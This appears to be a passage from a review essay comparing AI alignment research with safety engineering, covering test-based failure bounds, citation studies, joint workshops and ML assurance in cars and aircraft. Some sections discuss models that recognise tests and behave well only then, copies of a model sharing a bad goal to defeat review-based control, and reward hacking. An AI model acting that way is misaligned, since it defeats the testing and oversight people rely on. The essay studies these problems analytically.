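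Makers can reach such low figures by combining parts. If two channels each have a 10⁻⁵ probability of failing in a given hour, and they fail independently, the probability that both fail in that hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰. The multiplication is valid only if nothing disables both at once, so the FAA recommends looking for common causes of failure, such as a specification error, lightning or a maintenance mistake. The FAA also accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system, and it lets makers of such systems rely on a disciplined development process.

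Alignment theorists, such as those at MIRI, reason from assumptions about agents that nobody has built. They can do this before there is anything to test, and they may find dangers that existing systems do not yet pose. However, their conclusions hold only for machines that match the assumptions.

### What a thousand clean answers prove

A simple calculation shows how much a test without failures can prove. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The probability of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

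(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

*Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) gives the same derivation. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have operated on more than 30 patients without a complication, as a reminder that zero observed events does not mean zero risk.

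| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

If a language model answers 1,000 prompts without a harmful reply, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a service handling a million similar prompts a day would give 3,000 harmful replies.

To demonstrate aviation's target in the same way, a maker would need three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure. That would take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, flying day and night, more than 340 years. Similar arithmetic limits what road tests can prove about self-driving cars. Dividing a system into independent parts helps because testing each part can be much more practical, as with the 300,000 hours needed for one channel in the earlier example.

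Navaie uses the billion-hour figure only as an analogy, because alignment researchers have no long accident record, no well-defined list of failures and no guarantee that a system's behaviour stays the same. A large AI developer could probably run three billion prompts, although something would have to judge all the answers. The greater difficulty is that the prompts may not be independent trials.

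### When the model can recognise a test

Test results can depend on one another for ordinary reasons. If a team writes 1,000 prompts from ten templates, the model may pass or fail all 100 prompts from a template together. The test then provides an amount of evidence closer to that of ten independent trials than 1,000.

The problem is worse if the model can recognise a test. Suppose it misbehaves in some fraction of real uses but always behaves well when it notices a test. If it recognises all 1,000 prompts, it will pass however large that fraction is, so the testers learn nothing about real use. If it recognises 900, only the other 100 count as evidence, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to 3%. The testers can't make this correction because they don't know how many prompts the model recognised. The formula assumes that the n results are independent, but here many of them depend on whether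 the model knows it is being tested.

Amodei and colleagues suggested "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that an agent could exploit but shouldn't, with a monitor that stops the agent if it does. They warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trip wire and cause harm in a less obvious way. Navaie adds that passing a test may be evidence of deceptive alignment. This would be true only if deceptive models passed more often than honest ones, and Navaie does not measure how often models hide their behaviour in tests.

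### One opaque component, possibly an adversary

Buck Shlegeris works on safety measures that should hold even if an AI tries to defeat them. In *Is AI takeover like a nuclear meltdown?*, Shlegeris calls safety engineering probably the most methodical field at arguing that a system is very unlikely to fail, but considers it a poor model for this work. Engineering accidents generally come from unexpected interactions between the components of a complex system. An AI deployment may have few components, and most of the danger may lie in one that nobody understands. That component might also look for ways around the safeguards, whereas safety engineers mostly don't face an adversary.

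Shlegeris finds a closer parallel in employees who abuse their access to a company's computers. However, 90% of a company's staff are very unlikely to be spies, while copies of the same model could easily all have the same bad goal. A company with few spies can protect itself by having a randomly chosen colleague review each change, but this achieves nothing if the reviewer is another copy of the model with the same goal. For the same reason, developers cannot multiply the failure rates of two copies as if they were independent aircraft channels. The FAA's advice to look for common causes also applies to these copies, but it does not include a method for finding a shared goal inside a neural network.

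A commenter objected that a neural network has an enormous number of parts, since each of its adjustable numbers could count as one. Shlegeris replied that thinking about them one at a time doesn't help, so in practice the model is a single piece. High-hazard industries have some experience with adversaries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires power plants to withstand armed attackers who have help from inside, and it stages mock attacks to test the guards. Shlegeris doubts that this experience provides much of a general method that others could use, and also concedes that specialists in insider threats have no systematic way to judge whether their safeguards are sufficient. Turning away from safety engineering therefore gives up a lot, because people in that field have worked on that question for decades.

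Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at the Berkman Klein Center, objected from the other direction after a workshop on safety design at MIT (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). He complained that "AI safety" treats AI as a system when it is only a component of one, and urged people to build safe systems instead of waiting for safe AI. Shlegeris also wants safeguards that work around an untrustworthy model, so he and Snover agree on more than their complaints suggest. They still disagree about whether the component will behave like a faulty part or an adversary.

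### Ten alignment papers

If alignment researchers cannot rely on ordinary test results, they have more reason to check one another's work. In a pilot study published in July 2026, Navaie looked for signs of such checking in ten papers: four on learning from human feedback, three on adversarial testing and safety evaluation, two on the internal workings of models and one on robustness.

| Practice | Papers | 95% confidence interval |
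|---|---|---|
| Independent verification of the central claim | 0 of 10 | 0–27.8% |
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 16.8–68.7% |
| Substantial discussion of limitations or remaining risk | 9 of 10 | 59.6–98.2% |

Only four of the ten papers had worst-case results, and all four were on adversarial testing and robustness, where such results are the subject of the research. Navaie calls the discussion of limitations a deliberately low bar. In a separate audit of eight influential papers, none received any credit for a structured record of its assumptions and unknowns.

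Navaie coded the ten papers alone, so nobody can yet tell whether another reader would have agreed. A larger study with at least 30 papers and two coders is under way. The pilot also has no comparison group from mainstream machine learning or safety engineering, so it cannot show that alignment researchers do worse than others. To assess independent verification, Navaie checked whether each paper cited a replication, outside audit or external adversarial test of its own central claim. Other teams usually replicate a result after publication, so this method would miss their work.

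Navaie proposes a code of research practice that draws partly on safety engineering. It would require at least one independent and deliberately hostile replication of every major safety claim. Navaie says the code is still a proposal and needs a trial with a journal, funder or laboratory to show whether it improves the research.

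## What citation and co-authorship studies show about the separation

If two fields are separate, their researchers should rarely cite each other or write papers together. Several groups have looked for such patterns in and around AI safety, but none appears to have counted citations or co-authors between alignment and safety-critical engineering. The most detailed studies measure the gap between AI safety and AI ethics, whose researchers study harms such as biased decisions and loss of privacy.

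### Co-authors in AI safety and AI ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, mostly on machine learning and language processing, held between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model judged relevant. They labelled a paper pure safety or pure ethics if all its matching keywords came from one list, and mixed if they came from both. They labelled each author the same way, using all of that author's papers together.

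Roytburg and Miller then linked every two authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They found that 83.1% of links joined people from the same field. Two groups of similar size would reach about 50% by chance. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. It may look odd that the total is higher than both, but a link between the fields lowers both groups' figures and counts only once in the total. With a links inside safety, b inside ethics and c between them:

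a/(a + c) = 0.735

b/(b + c) = 0.682

(a + b)/(a + b + c) = 0.831

The first two equations imply the third, which does not allow for a mixed group. Yet 51% of the authors in the network were mixed, meaning they had used keywords from both lists. The calculation seems either to omit them or to assign each of them to one side, so the 83% does not show how many authors were mixed.

Part of the 83% also follows from the method. An author's label depends on the same papers that create the links, so two people who have published only with each other always get the same label. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks with randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling removes this built-in agreement, so the comparison can't correct for it.

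Their abstract also attributes more than 85% of the connections between the fields to just 5% of papers. The underlying results concern authors, not papers. They give the share of shortest paths, the shortest chains of co-authors from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher, that pass through the best-connected people:

| Authors with the most co-authors | Actual network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired at random |
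|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

The top 5% would carry 86.4% of the paths even if the labels were random, so this concentration is weak evidence of a split. Chains of up to five links connected only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% after random relabelling, which is better evidence.

None of the twelve conferences specialises in safety-critical systems. If an alignment researcher and an avionics engineer co-wrote a paper for SafeComp, a long-running conference on computer safety, it would not appear in the data.

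*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined the same gap by having a language model score 3,555 papers. The model classified 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers as never referring to the other field. The headline figure of 95.4% "disengaged" papers also includes those that cite the other field without discussing its positions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves and at first agreed only moderately with the model. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final agreement is not fully independent.

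### What a search for "robust" finds

In their review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety research is a natural extension of traditional technological safety. This seems to contradict the idea that alignment and safety engineering are separate, but the conclusion depends largely on which papers they counted.

In November 2023 they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following references from 11 influential works, and after screening they had 383. A map of the terms that occurred together had four clusters, and they matched each with an older discipline:

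- *Human and social aims*, such as trust and accountability, with safety in aviation and medicine.
- *Safe reinforcement learning* with control theory and systems engineering.
- *Supervised learning*, in which a model learns from labelled examples, with reliability engineering.
- *Adversarial attacks and defences* with cybersecurity.

"Robust" is a common word in statistics, so it brings in work on classifiers that tolerate noisy data. Noise and outliers were the most frequent type of risk in the 383 papers. The least frequent was undesirable behaviour, which covers agents that modify themselves or resist correction, the subjects that worried MIRI. The review also left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research, as its authors acknowledge. A bibliometric analysis from 2020 had named value alignment the most important long-term topic in AI safety, so the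 choice of material can greatly affect which topics appear prominent.

The screening probably removed many engineers' papers too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded papers whose contribution was specific to one application, and safety engineers usually work on a particular kind of machine. Some engineering work did remain. Kasirzadeh reports in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, published by Tech Policy Press, that the papers came partly from established safety-engineering outlets. But much of the remaining work was ordinary machine learning, which lies somewhere between the two fields.

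The review's case for continuity is based on similar goals. Someone who trains a classifier to cope with mislabelled pictures and someone who adds a spare hydraulic pump to an aircraft both want reliability, but neither needs to have read the other's work. The review is more convincing on its main point, that many people work on AI safety without being motivated by existential risk.

### Citations between alignment and engineering

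CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* comes closest to providing the missing count of citations between AI alignment and safety engineering. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has a map of science that groups publications by their citations, but it searched the map only for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Researchers could use the same map to look for links between reward learning and hazard analysis.

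*What Holds AI Safety Together*, by social science doctoral students, covers 200 papers hand-picked to represent the field's canon. Over 95% of the papers' 1,815 authors belonged to one connected co-authorship network. The students considered analysing citations but found them harder to interpret than co-authorship, partly because a citation can express either approval or criticism. Their result describes how closely AI safety researchers are connected to each other, but does not show whether engineers are among them.

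Judging by their titles, none of the 58 works that Roytburg and Miller cite, or of the 170 that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites, is about hazard analysis, safety cases or safety standards. Two papers are far too few to estimate how often alignment research cites safety engineering, and Roytburg and Miller had little reason to cite engineers because they were writing about ethics. There seems to be no matching count of how often engineers cite alignment research.

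Alignment papers that cite engineers are easy to find. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) takes its definition of safety from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT and one of the best-known writers on system safety, the branch of safety engineering that includes people and organisations. By this definition, a system is safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms. The definition is useful because it separates safety from alignment. A model may be trying to do what its developer intends and fail for lack of ability, and a developer with bad intentions could use alignment to make a model more dangerous.

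The textbook chapter *Safety Engineering*, from the AI Safety Book, also cites Leveson and recommends learning from aircraft and nuclear power plants. Navaie cites her too, along with DO-178C and a standard for medical devices. These examples show that the two fields are not completely isolated, but they are better evidence of borrowed definitions and principles than of a method being used.

Some of the contact between the two fields is criticism. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) uses Leveson's work to criticise the International AI Safety Report, a survey of AI risks by a large international group of experts. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) objects that AI developers treat a system as safe if it does what they intended, even though a system can meet a well-meant specification and still cause harm. Feakins and colleagues complain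 that some alignment researchers use the safety-case literature in ways that assurance specialists might dispute. A citation count would record all of this as contact, so identifying the criticism would also require reading the citations.

### Forums, conferences and standards

Alignment researchers publish much of their work as preprints and forum posts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety, so they gathered part of their set of safety papers from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They took their AI ethics papers from the proceedings of two conferences.

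Safety engineers publish at the SafeComp conference and in specialist journals, and they work through standards bodies. *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025), a paper on electric aircraft that take off vertically, is one example of this literature. STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is a hazard analysis method that looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback in a system of controllers. The paper cites analyses of autonomous ships, a hydrogen-powered railway and an escalator's emergency brake, among others. Several of the works it cites appeared in *Safety Science*, and one in *Reliability Engineering & System Safety*.

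The two literatures overlap in conference and workshop proceedings. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, analysed 608 documents in Scopus that mention "AI safety" or "safe AI". The most common outlets were:

| Outlet | Documents |
|---|---|
| Lecture Notes in Computer Science | 50 |
| CEUR Workshop Proceedings | 31 |
| Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems | 17 |
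| Philosophical Studies | 12 |

The top two are series that publish proceedings from many events, including SafeComp and the SafeAI, AISafety and WAISE workshops, which brought engineers and AI researchers together. The third is the proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

About 52 of the 608 documents had the keyword "safety engineering", but this does not necessarily mean that the work used engineers' methods. Yampolskiy was the most prolific author in the collection, with 25 documents, and his "AI Safety Engineering" involved no hazard analysis.

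Xingyu Zhao and Xiaowei Huang, two of the central figures in Azmi and colleagues' map of co-authors, helped write a study of STPA using ChatGPT, which the paper on electric aircraft cites. So people who know both literatures are near the centre of this collection. They could easily be less central in the 200-paper canon, which its compilers built partly from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

Safety cases for AI are another subject that both fields work on. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviewed 112 studies, whose numbers rose sharply from 2024. Of these, 40 were journal articles, 35 were preprints, 31 were conference papers and six were of other types, so authors with different publishing habits now write on the same subject.

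These habits make the separation hard to measure, because studies that rely on Scopus or co-authorship data miss some of the work most typical of each field. Scopus does not cover forum posts, where alignment researchers do much of their arguing. Engineers put much of their shared knowledge into standards, which usually name a committee or organisation instead of individual authors, so a co-authorship study misses the people who wrote them.

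### An engineer's talks with AI organisations

One systems safety engineer has described how several AI organisations responded to an offer of help, which publication data cannot show. The engineer, who has designed safety cases and attended police-led investigations of failure sites, told the effective altruism community of meeting serious scepticism about whether system safety applied to the organisations' work, and of finding that they preferred traditional computer science techniques. As far as the engineer and colleagues knew, nobody was using system safety methods in AI safety in any meaningful way.

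This is one person's account, and it does not name the organisations. The engineer shares the alignment community's concern about existential risk, so simple hostility towards that community is unlikely to explain the complaint. The engineer also partly blamed other engineers, saying that many assume existing methods will transfer cleanly to AI and that many refuse to accept that AI risk is a problem.

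The engineer thought that the two fields often describe the same failure in different words. When specifying an autonomous system, the engineer's team had to imagine every way it might follow an instruction literally but defeat its purpose. Alignment researchers study this as specification gaming, as with OpenAI's boat circling its lagoon. The engineer offered three possible reasons for the distance between the fields: safety engineering methods may not scale to AI, engineers may have explained them badly, or people in AI may still equate safety with testing what a model can do.

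### Is AI safety a branch of safety engineering?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give a more principled reason for keeping some distance from safety engineering. They argue that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI belongs to AI safety. They reject the view, which they call the Engineering Conception, that work belongs to the field to the extent that it applies the distinctive methods of safety engineering to AI.

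Harding and Kirk-Giannini test each definition by asking whether it explains what the field's typical projects have in common, and whether adopting it would help reduce harm. They think the Engineering Conception fails both tests. It would exclude research on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power, a question that engineering methods are poorly suited to settle. If funders and governments adopted it, they would also give such research lower priority and consult fewer of the people who do it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harms from autonomous, agentic AI.

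The example of power-seeking is strong because MIRI's arguments about off switches did not come from a hazard analysis, and a field limited to established methods might have been slower to produce them. Another example, licensing AI models according to the computing power used to train them, is weaker because nuclear operators also need site licences, and system safety includes regulators and organisations as well as machines.

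It is also unclear how many people hold the view they reject. They list 13 works that describe AI safety as continuous with safety engineering, but note that some make only the weaker claim that AI developers should learn from engineers. The list includes Yampolskiy and Fox's paper, which would fail the Engineering Conception's test.

Their argument does not contradict the milder claim. Harding and Kirk-Giannini class research on badly specified rewards as hazard identification and analysis, and work on unfamiliar inputs as an effort to make components more reliable. Their classification implies that safety engineers have relevant expertise in some of alignment's central problems. As practical steps, they recommend closer ties between researchers on social and catastrophic harms, through shared conferences and combined teams at AI companies, but they propose nothing similar for safety engineers.

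## Workshops that brought the two communities together

Safety engineers and AI researchers had been meeting for several years before Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommended shared conferences for other parts of the field. Three workshop series were created to bring the two groups together. SafeAI met at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and AISafety met at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering (WAISE) meets at SafeComp, which safety engineers host.

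### How the series began

SafeAI first met in Honolulu in January 2019. Its organisers came from CEA LIST, a French technology research institute; the universities of Cambridge, Liverpool and Valencia; and the defence company Lockheed Martin (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2019, *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019*). One of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to human survival. According to CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019), such workshops embed safety in the wider field of AI and give good safety research a place to appear.

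The organisers wanted papers on safety engineering, ethical design, regulation and standards. Their invitation also reached engineers directly when Mario Gleirscher, a visiting researcher at the University of York, forwarded it to a system safety mailing list in October 2018 (Gleirscher, 2018, *CfP*).

AISafety followed in Macao in August 2019, with several of the same organisers. *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Yu and colleagues, 2019) also lists as organisers Freddy Lécué of Thales, an aerospace and defence company, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. According to the call for papers (EasyChair, *AISafety 2019*), the assumptions behind traditional safety engineering are inadequate for systems in which machine learning interacts with the world. The organisers evidently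 expected engineers' methods to change as well.

WAISE is probably the oldest of the three. Its eighth edition was in 2025 and its ninth in 2026, so it began in 2018 if it has met every year. SafeAI's *The AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* lists WAISE and AISafety as related workshops.

### Which series still meet

| Series | Host conference | First edition | Latest known edition |
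|---|---|---|---|
| WAISE | SafeComp | 2018, counting back | 2026 |
| SafeAI | AAAI | January 2019 | February 2023 |
| AISafety | IJCAI | August 2019 | August 2024 |

SafeAI seems to have stopped after its fifth edition, in Washington. Its website still carries the call for that meeting, and AAAI did not include it in the 2024 workshop programme. AISafety lasted a little longer. It merged with a workshop on safe reinforcement learning for its 2023 edition, then met alone in South Korea in 2024. By then it was small. Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* that they accepted eight of 11 submissions. IJCAI's workshop lists for 2025 and 2026 do not include the series.

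SafeComp, the engineers' conference, kept its workshop, WAISE. *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2025 Workshops* contains 43 papers from six workshops, including WAISE, and SafeComp's final programme for 2026 also included it.

The organisers do not appear to have explained why the other two stopped. A lack of interest in AI safety is an unlikely reason, because both host conferences now give the subject more space. MLCommons described a workshop on datasets and evaluators for AI safety at AAAI's 2025 meeting. dblp's *Fortieth AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a special track on alignment in the main conference. IJCAI's 2026 conference offered separate workshops on safe physical AI, trustworthy agents and the safety of AI-generated content, so a robotics researcher and a language-model researcher could both attend a safety workshop there without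 meeting.

### A map of AI safety

The organisers' most ambitious project was the AI Safety Landscape, an attempt to agree on what the field contains and what its terms mean. It began at AISafety in 2019. According to the University of York's *AI Safety 2019*, it took up the whole second day, and the speakers included John McDermid, the director of York's safety programme.

In *AI Safety Landscape*, Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020) planned a series of reports on the subfields of AI safety and their needs, practices and gaps. They hoped the reports might later become a formal body of knowledge, the kind of reference work that established engineering professions have. They also wanted to coordinate with three efforts to map the field that the two communities had already started separately, by the Future of Life Institute, York and DeepMind.

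The group met again in February 2020 at Bloomberg's offices. The participants wanted an interactive online guide with different entry points for researchers, engineers and regulators, though they weren't sure whether it should be a wiki. They noticed that the draft categories left out policy and governance, and discussed whether ethics needed a category of its own.

They also discussed whether AGI belonged on the map at all. Some of its safety problems, such as value alignment, have counterparts in present-day systems, which was a reason to include it. But AGI was still hypothetical, and some of its problems would not appear in practice until much more powerful systems existed, so engineers and regulators might have little use for them in the near term. That objection was reasonable in 2020, but it is much weaker now that companies build general-purpose models into products that engineers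 and regulators have to assess. The participants also wondered whether risk assessment for AI needed a different starting point from the usual one in safety engineering, perhaps the study of how machines behave.

People from more than a dozen organisations offered to contribute. Espinoza and his colleagues promised a specification within a couple of months and another meeting at IJCAI in Japan that summer. The 2020 workshop went online instead, which probably hindered a project that relied mainly on face-to-face meetings.

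*Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS)* (2021), an entry in a directory of standards organisations, describes an active consortium with almost the same name and the same plan for an online knowledge base. The consortium looks like a successor, although the entry lists no founders. There is no sign that either group finished the map, or that engineers or alignment researchers used any part of it.

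### Counting the papers and the people

If the workshops connected the fields, their programmes should contain work from both. For SafeAI and AISafety, the table below compares the first edition with the latest known one. It does not cover WAISE, whose papers may well focus more on engineering.

The 2019 titles come from the computer science bibliography dblp (*SafeAI@AAAI 2019*, 2019; *AISafety@IJCAI 2019*, 2019). The later titles come from the organisers' summaries, including *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023). Each paper, including posters, falls into at most one category, based on the subject indicated by its title and session heading. "Vehicles and robots" covers perception, planning, control or safety monitoring in those machines. "Alignment" covers an agent's goals, rewards or values, its side effects, its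 response to interruption, and AGI. The last column counts organisers and invited speakers from groups that work on alignment or existential risk.

| Programme | Papers | Vehicles and robots | Alignment | Language models | People from alignment or existential-risk groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAI 2019 | 21 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 of 6 |
| AISafety 2019 | 20 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 2 of 9 |
| SafeAI 2023 | 28 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 of 16 |
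| AISafety 2024 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 of 13 |

Some titles are hard to classify. A stricter count might leave "Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning" and "Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes" out of the alignment column for AISafety 2019, lowering the total from nine to seven. "Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems" could be added to the vehicle and robot papers at SafeAI 2023. Neither change would alter the overall pattern.

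In 2019, 14 of the 41 papers were about alignment and eight were about vehicles or robots. Of the 36 papers in the later programmes, two were about alignment and two were about vehicles or robots. Both topics had shrunk, and ordinary machine learning research made up much of the rest. At SafeAI 2023, for example, nine of the 28 titles were about adversarial attacks, hidden backdoors or poisoned data. The workshops did not turn into meetings about self-driving cars, although the organisers' employers might have suggested that they would. However, four programmes are too few to establish a trend, and the last one had only eight papers.

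Language models were absent from SafeAI 2023 partly because submissions closed on 11 November 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The organisers of AISafety later tried to catch up. Their call for papers, *AISafety 2024* on EasyChair, warned that language models may compromise human values with harmful or untruthful answers. They accepted two papers on language models, one on detecting unusual input text and one on recognising machine-written text, and neither title concerns a model's goals.

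Four people fill all seven places in the last column: Mallah three times, Ó hÉigeartaigh twice, and Stuart Russell and Mark Nitzberg once each. Russell and Nitzberg are included because they lead the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, an alignment research group. None of the four came from a frontier developer, although the column leaves out the Landscape talks on the second day of AISafety 2019. The 50 or so reviewers of SafeAI 2023 included people from Airbus, BMW and NASA, as well as Russell and Yampolskiy, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind.

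Researchers from AI developers did write papers for AISafety. Six people from DeepMind wrote two of the 2019 papers, among them Ramana Kumar, who had earlier worked on theorem provers with Fallenstein of MIRI. But alignment researchers had other workshops to attend. The Safe ML workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference, drew about 100 people that same year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019). By December 2023, alignment researchers had their own workshop in New Orleans, just before NeurIPS, according to *Past Events* by FAR.AI, a research organisation. FAR.AI invited leading machine learning researchers from companies and universities to discuss problems such as how to oversee AI systems.

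### Lists of hazards and penalties for side effects

The early workshop programmes included two approaches that might have complemented each other. At SafeAI in 2019, Philip Koopman and Frank Fratrik took the engineers' approach of listing what could go wrong, asking how many operating conditions, objects and events the designers of a self-driving car have to consider. Seven months later, at AISafety, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues from DeepMind presented a way to discourage harms that nobody has listed. Their method penalises an agent when its actions put more situations out of its reach than doing nothing would have. It would penalise Amodei and colleagues' cleaning robot for breaking a vase, because the robot could never repair it.

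A designer could use the list for known hazards and the penalty for some of the rest, but no title in the two later programmes suggests that anyone tried this. The closest to a borrowed method at SafeAI 2023 was a system by Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor for classifying the causes of AI incidents, which is similar to what accident investigators do. It applies to AI failures of all kinds and is not specific to alignment.

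The organisers also encouraged criticism of the papers. In their opening remarks, Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2022, *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*) told participants that someone could probably criticise any of the papers harshly, because with so many perspectives in the room each author had most likely missed something. They asked participants to be critical but constructive. At SafeAI 2023, each session had a discussant who critically reviewed its papers before a general debate. The summaries don't record what the discussants said or whether any author revised a paper as a result.

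The invited speakers were more evenly mixed between the two communities than the papers were. In 2023, Russell, Nitzberg and Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist from Beijing, held a panel on AGI and alignment, while engineers from Thales, Valeo and CEA held another on Confiance.ai, a French programme on trustworthy AI for industry. Martin Rothfelder of Siemens spoke about driverless regional trains. At AISafety in 2024, the keynotes were about aviation certification and Confiance.ai, and no speaker came from the alignment community.

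Ibrahim Habli, an engineer at York, co-wrote the invited paper on assuring autonomous systems at AISafety in 2019 and a paper on machine learning assurance at SafeAI in 2023. By 2026 he was writing about safety cases for frontier AI with Feakins and Morgan. The workshops may have helped to introduce him to alignment research. But he was already working on safety cases in healthcare in 2016, and York had its own programme on autonomous systems, so he might easily have reached the subject without them.

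A better test would be whether engineers later cited the DeepMind papers, or whether alignment researchers cited "Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning", which Alec Banks and Rob Ashmore presented at SafeAI in 2019. No one seems to have published such a test. The workshops' demonstrable effects are modest. They gave both groups a peer-reviewed place to publish, and for a few years their organising committees brought together people who would otherwise have had little reason to meet.

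### Newer meetings

The University of Kent's *About AI-SS 2026* describes a 2026 workshop on AI safety and security whose organisers also want to bridge the dependability and AI research communities. They are interested in healthcare, transport, energy and nuclear sites. Engineers were still announcing an aim to connect the two communities eight years after the first WAISE, which suggests that they do not consider the earlier attempts sufficient.

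Governments have also begun to organise meetings, and these have produced more published results than the Landscape did. Singapore held international exchanges on AI safety research in April 2025 and May 2026, and each led to a published list of priorities. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updates the first list to reflect the spread of autonomous agents and the growth of misuse. Mallah and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked on the Landscape, a similar project, both took part in the 2025 exchange. A list of priorities is easier to agree on than a shared vocabulary, though, and it doesn't require either field to adopt the other's methods. The UK institute's November 2024 conference, for which Bloomfield and Rushby wrote their paper, dealt more directly with an engineering method, the safety case.

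Language models have also become a topic at SafeComp outside WAISE. The *DAIES Workshop Tentative Program*, for a new SafeComp workshop in 2026 on dependable AI in embedded systems, includes a paper by Feakins, Habli, Kim Littler and Robert Palin on whether language models can meet the safety requirements for use in cars.

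## Assurance of machine learning in cars and aircraft

The vehicle papers at these workshops came out of a much larger programme. While alignment researchers were studying the goals of future AI systems, engineers were trying to justify using neural networks in cars and aircraft, where failures can kill people. They worked mainly on components that recognise things, such as camera systems that detect pedestrians. Both industries already had regulators, accident records and detailed software standards, but the standards were poorly suited to learned components.

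### Why nobody can specify a pedestrian

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for the safety of electronics and software in cars. Engineers who follow it start with a hazard analysis and grade each hazard from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous work. They turn the resulting safety goals into requirements, the requirements into a design and the design into code, and they check each stage against the one before. Makers of airborne software who follow DO-178C produce a similar chain from requirements to lines of code.

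A neural network breaks this chain because its developers train it on examples instead of specifying what it should do. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, noted that the training set takes the place of a specification but is always incomplete. They also doubted that anyone could write a complete specification. An engineer can state that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall and use this to reject some false detections, but no list of such rules separates pedestrians from everything else.

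Checks on the code are also much less useful for neural networks. For the most critical software, DO-178C calls for tests that exercise every decision in the code. A neural network's code mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so a few images can run nearly all of it. Such a test barely examines the millions of adjustable numbers that hold what the network has learned. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) gives code inspection and coverage measurement as examples of ISO 26262 requirements that cannot apply to learned software.

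Salay and colleagues reviewed the standard's 34 techniques for individual units of software and found that about 40% did not apply at all. One of these, not using the same variable name for several purposes, has no counterpart in a trained network. Others still worked, such as fault injection, in which engineers break some of a network's links and watch what happens.

Salay and colleagues, who were at the University of Waterloo in Canada, also used the idea of reward hacking from alignment research. Citing "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", they imagined a car that receives a penalty for driving too close to other traffic and learns to exploit weaknesses in its sensors so that it no longer registers the distance. They thought engineers could trace this to a fault in the reward and handle it under the existing standard. The idea had reached the literature on car safety about a year after Amodei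 and colleagues wrote about it, although one paper is not evidence that any carmaker changed its practice.

### Limiting the domain

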